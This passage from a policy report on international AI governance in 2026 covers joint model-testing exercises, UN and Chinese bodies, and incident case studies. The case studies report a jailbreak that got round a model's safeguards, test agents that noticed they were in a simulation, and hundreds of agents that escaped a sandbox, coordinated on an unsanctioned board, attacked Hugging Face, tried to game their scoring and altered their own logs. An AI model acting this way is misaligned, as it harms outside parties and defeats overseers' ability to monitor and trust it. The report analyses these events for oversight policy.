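The institutes also had another AI model judge the answers, since human reviewers are slow and expensive. It disagreed with the humans on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Often the tested model had given a warning and then harmful help. In one case the testers asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model suggested consulting a lawyer but also explained what kind of hair sample would work. The AI judge accepted this answer, but the human reviewer rejected it.

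### Testing agents

The third and largest exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led those on cyberattacks (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026).

To test for fraud and leaks, the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. One agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. These rates reflect more than safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools. With only 156 tasks per language, a 46% pass rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

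UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* found that the AI judges did worse than before, with verdicts that differed from those of humans on roughly 23% and 28% of tasks. They classed one request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Some agents also detected that they were in a simulation. One created a fake identity for a Social Security application, then described the task as an exercise and urged responsible use.

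To measure cyberattack ability, the British, EU and Australian testers ran two open models on 119 hacking problems under varied conditions. Changing the prompt made no significant difference, unlike in the 2024 reading test. Doubling the text limit for each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. But the agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the problems they failed, so the scores may understate their ability. An inspector would need to check the effects of prompts, token limits and faults again for each model and test.

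### Who ran the tests

The countries that led each exercise also ran the models. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded every member's role in all three exercises and found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Kiswahili was the language Kenya had contributed.

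The records cannot show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Either way, a government that only receives results has to trust the government that produced them, which would be a problem if the two were rivals. The United States took no part in the third exercise, although the cyber testers used software the US institute had written. Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise.

The exercises tested only the measurement part of shared inspection. None involved a model known to be unreleased, no company had to reveal a secret, and no government would have lost anything from a bad result. The institutes could freely share code and transcripts, which is how they found the error in the mathematics scores. Inspectors examining a rival country's best model could probably share much less.

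The network (NAAIMES) completed its first guide to good testing practice in July 2026. This voluntary guide for outside evaluators covers how to run an evaluation, track the results and debug it (NAAIMES, 2026). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) adds that members will next work on guidance for testing agents. They are still discussing how much evaluators should publish. Canada's institute favours publishing as much as possible, except details that would help someone build a weapon or get around a model's safeguards.

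### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The United Nations created two AI bodies in 2025, one for evidence and one for discussion. The evidence body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts from all five UN regions. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, co-chair it. The General Assembly approved the panel's appointment in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

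The panel presented its first report in July. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises its findings. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The length of software task that AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control these agents lag behind. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. That probably helps the panel keep the trust of governments that disagree, but it means somebody else must decide what level of risk is too high.

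Governments were supposed to take up such questions at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN members could attend, along with companies, researchers and campaigners. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The early IAEA attracted members with similar help, by offering them nuclear technology, but the UN dialogue has no technology to share and no inspectors to send.

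The scientific panel has a three-year mandate, but the dialogue is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues summarised a later discussion in which participants called the Geneva talks abstract, though some valued them as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence global AI rules.

### A one-year deadline

At the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on governments to develop, within a year, a worldwide framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief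 calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

The next day the UN chief told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). In September he had also warned that isolated pauses would not solve the problem if nobody could verify them (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Anthropic announced such a pause two months later.

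Guterres cannot order governments to meet his deadline, and he leaves office at the end of December. Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga and one of the candidates to succeed him, went further than he has, telling AFP in September that countries should regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), which carries the AFP story, gives no mechanism beyond an agreement between the United States and China. A-Baki acknowledged that the Security Council was paralysed but did not commit to changing which countries hold a veto. Her proposal therefore leaves out enforcement, which has been the hardest part of nuclear regulation to make work.

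Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general and another candidate for UN secretary-general, knows that problem well. But Envoy's *AI Will Test the Next UN Secretary-General* criticises him for offering relatively little on how to govern AI.

### China's new organisation

China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement at a conference in Shanghai a year later. Its headquarters will probably be in that city.

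Chinese officials present the organisation as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation, and as a more open alternative to an exclusive club. Tanner and colleagues report no power to inspect companies or penalise states. Participants in their discussion described the signatories as mostly large emerging economies, with no Western countries and few African ones. They thought the launch was more about appearances than clear commitments, and that China had done more for other countries by releasing open models. Anonymous remarks at a Brookings event are weak evidence of what the organisation will become. The IAEA's safeguards were also very limited in its first decade.

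China has begun to organise testing too. In July a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and their capacity to evaluate large models. If that succeeds, two networks could test the same models and get different scores, without the shared code that let the American, British and Singaporean institutes find out why their own scores differed.

### The Manchester Compact

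Britain wants to bring both sides into one agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must unite behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham hopes to turn this principle into a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The compact would call for measures including human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

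The G20 has no permanent staff, and its declarations do not bind its members. It works by consensus, so either the United States or China could weaken a declaration. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable as obstacles.

Britain has also decided to seek this agreement before it passes an AI law, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) explains. The government has a reason to wait, because a British law alone would reach only part of a global industry. But in the nuclear system, international checks build on national ones. A compact that called for independent checks would have little effect in Britain unless somebody there had the legal power to carry them out. There is also a technical difficulty.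 The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

| Body | Setting rules | Checking compliance | Stopping an activity | Responding to an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
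| Network of AI institutes | Publishes voluntary guidance on testing | Develops shared tests but inspects nobody | No power | No formal role |
| UN scientific panel | Supplies evidence without recommendations | No role | No power | No role |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discusses possible rules | No role | No power | No role |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Promotes cooperation | No known power | No known power | No known role |
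| Manchester Compact, if adopted | Would state common principles | Would call for independent checks | No power proposed | Would call for incident reporting |

Outside these bodies, the G7 countries have a voluntary reporting system called the Hiroshima AI Process, under which companies describe how they manage AI risks. The G7 updated it in May 2026, but the leaders did not mention it in their June statements.

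### What the United States and China want

President Trump opposes strong international rules. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) quotes him telling foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", although he accepted that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. Earlier that month, according to Reuters, he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. International rules limited to a short list of dangers might be compatible with these remarks, but an agency that licensed American companies would not be.

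His administration has put more effort into trade than into safety rules. Its Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories after a summit in June. Tanner and colleagues report that many members want reassurance that they will keep access to American models. At the summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of AI-driven growth. At the UN dialogue the following month, a White House adviser spoke for the administration about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

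China supports international institutions more openly, especially those it can lead. It talks mainly about helping other countries build AI, which requires little of it and wins support. The risk categories in recent international safety reports also appear in Chinese AI law, but experts in the Brookings discussion disagreed about how seriously Chinese policymakers take catastrophic risk. China has not offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, which would be much harder than supporting a cooperation body.

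### Rival forums and a common standard

The United States and China both belong to the UN and the G20, but neither body has AI inspectors. The network that can test models does not include China, and the United States skipped its latest exercise. During the Cold War, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the IAEA and wanted its inspections of other countries to work.

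A standard without the United States would leave out about three-quarters of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. One without China would leave out much less, but it would not stop people elsewhere from downloading Chinese models. Some companies are already turning to those models where American ones are too expensive or hard to get. Governments that want AI quickly could also join whichever group requires less, which would give both groups a reason to keep their requirements low.

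Agreement on narrower subjects looks more realistic. In 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a British-led statement on AI risks, and in November 2024 their presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts in the Brookings discussion suggested cooperation on incidents involving open models, or on reporting AI risks to the financial system. China could also take part in a joint test of a model with published weights. Neither country would have to reveal a secret, because anyone can already download the model.

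## Cases in which companies and governments had to act together

Between June and December 2026, AI companies and governments had to deal with several emergencies and disputes that no existing rule fully covered. Public accounts of four of them are detailed enough to show who knew what, who could act, and where a warning or decision stalled. These cases are a poor guide to how often such events happen, because the public learned of them mainly through press leaks and company announcements.

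### The order that shut down Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to find and fix flaws in software. Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards, went to the public. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and nobody had objected.

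On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called senior officials. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards, and had used it to make Fable identify software flaws. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so officials had some reason to take the warning seriously. At least five other companies also called. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's statement give the sequence for the next day, a Friday:

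- In the early hours, officials began trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. They talked for hours and failed.
- At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down because of a "national security threat" that it did not describe.
- At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. No foreign national could use either version without a licence, whether inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign staff.
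- By about 10 p.m., users had lost access. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too.

The two sides disagree about whether the order was necessary. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a White House official told Politico the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours and used export controls only as "a last resort". Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only minor flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but all eight other models that the company later tested could do the same, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

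That evidence comes from Anthropic, but nearly 80 cybersecurity experts argued in an open letter that Anthropic's models were not uniquely good at finding flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had read Amazon's report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. The order looks like an overreaction based on what is public, but the government has not published its evidence, so officials may have known about something worse.

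Some observers suspected that officials were acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The suspicion became less convincing two weeks later, when officials put similar pressure on OpenAI.

A more basic problem was that nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before a government withdraws a model. Anthropic had warned at the launch that people would probably find jailbreaks. It has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would presumably score low on the first measure. A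 government could use the scale, but it should not leave the scoring to the companies whose models it might withdraw.

### Why the government used export law

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department often uses these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the order unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreigner in the world.

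The letter relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

It is doubtful whether either power covers this case. Anthropic's customers send requests to the model over the internet and get answers back, but they don't receive the model itself. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court to overturn the order.

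Export law was also badly suited to the danger. It sorts people by nationality, so the letter allowed an American criminal to use Fable but barred a Canadian who worked on its safeguards. A commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests officials chose export controls because no other legal tool was immediately available. The FRONTIER Act would provide a better tool, but to use it the Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk and give reasons. The Amazon report alone would probably not have been enough to support that finding.

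Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests.

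The Commerce Department's civilian testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, according to Anthropic. Lutnick could have asked his own staff there to check Amazon's claim before he signed the letter. Finding out whether other models could do the same thing would probably have taken days, not weeks.

### GPT-5.6 and the permission nobody gave

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved. OpenAI objected that this process should not become "the long-term default",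 according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

The testing centre then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The public release followed on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*).

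The GPT 5.6 release went better than the Fable case because the government tested the model before its public release and customers waited only 13 days. OpenAI said it had received a green light, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

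The official described the law correctly, because Trump's June order rules out compulsory licences. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor refuse a request and lose its two best products the same day. An informal request gives a company no written decision to appeal and the public no way to judge whether officials were right. A formal licence would have been easier to challenge, though a heavier burden on paper.

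### How allied countries reacted

Britain's institute had helped test Fable, but Britain lost access along with everyone else. Its government spent the weekend asking for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The EU had been offered Mythos in early June after weeks of talks and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Brussels had to negotiate with both Washington and Anthropic to get it back.

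Other leaders raised the shutdown at the G7 summit that week. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reported that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said "we won't buy any models made by these companies" if someone could switch them off overnight. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for broad access to American models. Canada's Mark Carney compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis, because so many organisations depended on one supplier. *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*, by Rose, Rinke and Payne, reported that the leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access. Such a deal would help favoured countries and leave the rest as exposed as before.

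The immediate damage was probably modest. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and open models could do most of the same work. Organisations defending against cyberattacks lost more because they most needed the strongest model.

The effect on shared testing may last longer. Anthropic later released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute first, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute did get an early version of Mythos 5.2, but the international network of AI institutes still depends on access that one government can withdraw. An international agency would have the same weakness unless it had its own legal right to see American models.

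### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off some of their safeguards and put them in an environment that it believed was isolated from the internet. AI agents running on the models got out and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives most of the dates:

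| Date | Event | Who knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face, which detects and stops the intrusion | Nobody |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | Nobody |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its own data | Nobody |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert | Nobody yet |
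| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility | Everyone |

OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that it notes any redactions by OpenAI that were important to its conclusions. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system.

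The agents had also tried to alter the records of their own actions. Most plans for inspecting AI companies rely on such records, so inspectors would have to consider that the model, and not only the company, might falsify them.

OpenAI asked METR to examine only 7 to 13 July, although the activity that led to the attack had begun in May. For the earlier period, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own report, in which the company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

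It is still unclear which authorities OpenAI told, or when. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. On 10 August an official from California's emergency services office told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported.

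Most of the incidents that SB 53 covers involve death or injury. The remaining category covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, noted in July that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. METR answered that question on 26 August, 16 days after the state official had said that no report was due, so California judged whether it needed a report without the facts that a report would have contained.

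OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, and SB 53's 15-day deadline would have given it until 4 August, so a broader law would not have made it do so sooner. The serious delay came earlier, in the week when Hugging Face knew about the attack but not who was behind it, and OpenAI did not know that its agents were involved. Only better monitoring could have shortened that week. A reporting law could still require companies to disclose similar escapes that harm nobody outside the company. Anthropic and Meta disclosed escapes of their own within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Nobody outside the industry knows how many others there have been.

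After the attack, a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A court can force a company to hand over documents and may make it pay, but this case began four months after the attack, too late to help contain it.

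### Three dismissals at OpenAI

METR's investigators relied on both logs and conversations with OpenAI's staff. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information.

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

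Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because neither the messages nor the investigation's findings are public. OpenAI has good reasons to keep some information confidential, since a careless message could expose security weaknesses or trade secrets. But OpenAI also decides what counts as careless. Even if it acted fairly in this case, an employee who is unsure whether they may share a fact will probably leave it out. METR would then get a more flattering picture of the company without anyone lying to it.

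American nuclear workers have legal protection when they take a safety concern to the NRC. California's SB 53 gives some AI safety staff similar protection if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. It does not extend this protection to reports made to outside evaluators such as METR. The state could add evaluators that it has approved, and a company could agree in writing with each evaluator on what staff may discuss and who settles disputes. Without such a rule, embedded evaluators may rely too much on the company's own account, as the reviewers at Davis-Besse did.

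### The encryption warnings

Encryption protects bank payments, medical records and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on some of this mathematics. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

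This was the best handover in the four cases, because the companies warned a competent authority before anyone was hurt. The authority's response is less clear. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The request was already weeks old, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei could not establish whether every company had agreed. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

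At the start of December, the NSA publicly urged organisations to move to newer encryption faster. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses did not affect the new standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The statement announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping other people develop attacks.

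One reason for secrecy is that a published method would help criminals immediately, while replacing encryption across a large organisation can take years. Intelligence officials also feared that China might steal the work. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objects to slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She favours careful disclosure and argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

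The companies' own statement supports this objection. If two of them found the weaknesses independently, a third company could too, and it might be in a country where the NSA cannot ask it to pause.

History also suggests that keeping an attack secret protects some people but leaves others vulnerable. While designing an American encryption standard in the 1970s, IBM discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers and kept it secret at the NSA's request. The standard resisted the attack, but designers elsewhere, unaware of the method, produced ciphers that it could break. Two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, rediscovered the method and published it around 1990, after it had been secret for about 15 years. With AI models doing the mathematics, the next such secret may last only months.

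A government can keep an attack secret and still tell people which systems to replace. The NSA did roughly this in its public warning, but only months after the private talks began. The delay matters because someone can record encrypted messages today and read them once there is a way to break the encryption. Someone who finds an ordinary software flaw usually gives the manufacturer about 90 days to fix it before publishing. Encryption has no single manufacturer. Banks and hospitals in every country use the same few encryption methods, and no international body was responsible for warning them.

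The NSA is also an awkward agency to decide when to warn foreigners, since its work includes reading their communications. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a "secret regulatory regime", although he considers the cooperation over encryption smart. His account relies on unnamed sources, but if it is right, the US government already has something close to a veto over frontier models, with no published criteria and no appeal.

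### Five kinds of failure

| Failure | Clearest example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Late information | OpenAI learned what its agents had done a week after the attack peaked | A legal duty to monitor agents during tests, and a short report of any escape |
| Unclear authority | Officials restricted GPT-5.6 and then said that no permission was needed | Written orders under a specific law, with reasons and a right of appeal |
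| Secrecy | Users of weak encryption waited months for a public warning | Early advice on which systems to replace, without details of the attack |
| Conflict of interest | OpenAI set the limits of METR's inquiry and judged its own staff's contacts with METR | Evaluators with a legal right to information, and protection for staff who talk to them |
| Effects abroad that nobody represents | Britain and the EU lost Fable and Mythos without notice | A duty to notify and consult other governments |

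Congress could address the first four without waiting for a treaty. The remedies would also reinforce one another. Officials who received reports early would have less reason to panic, and a regulator with clear powers would not need to stretch export law.

Reporting rules need to handle secrecy carefully, because a duty to report everything quickly could spread dangerous knowledge. A company should be able to tell a regulator about a weakness in encryption without the report reaching hundreds of people. This is easier if the regulator does not also collect intelligence.

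A stronger national regulator would not solve the problem of effects abroad and could make it worse. In June, the Commerce Department already had enough power to cut off most of the world in one evening, and a licensing agency might do the same through more formal procedures. The 1986 convention on notification of nuclear accidents is a modest model that gives affected countries a warning but no say over the reactor. A similar rule for AI could cover escaped agents, weak encryption and the sudden withdrawal of a widely used model. It would not have kept Fable available in Britain, but it would have given British hospitals some warning.
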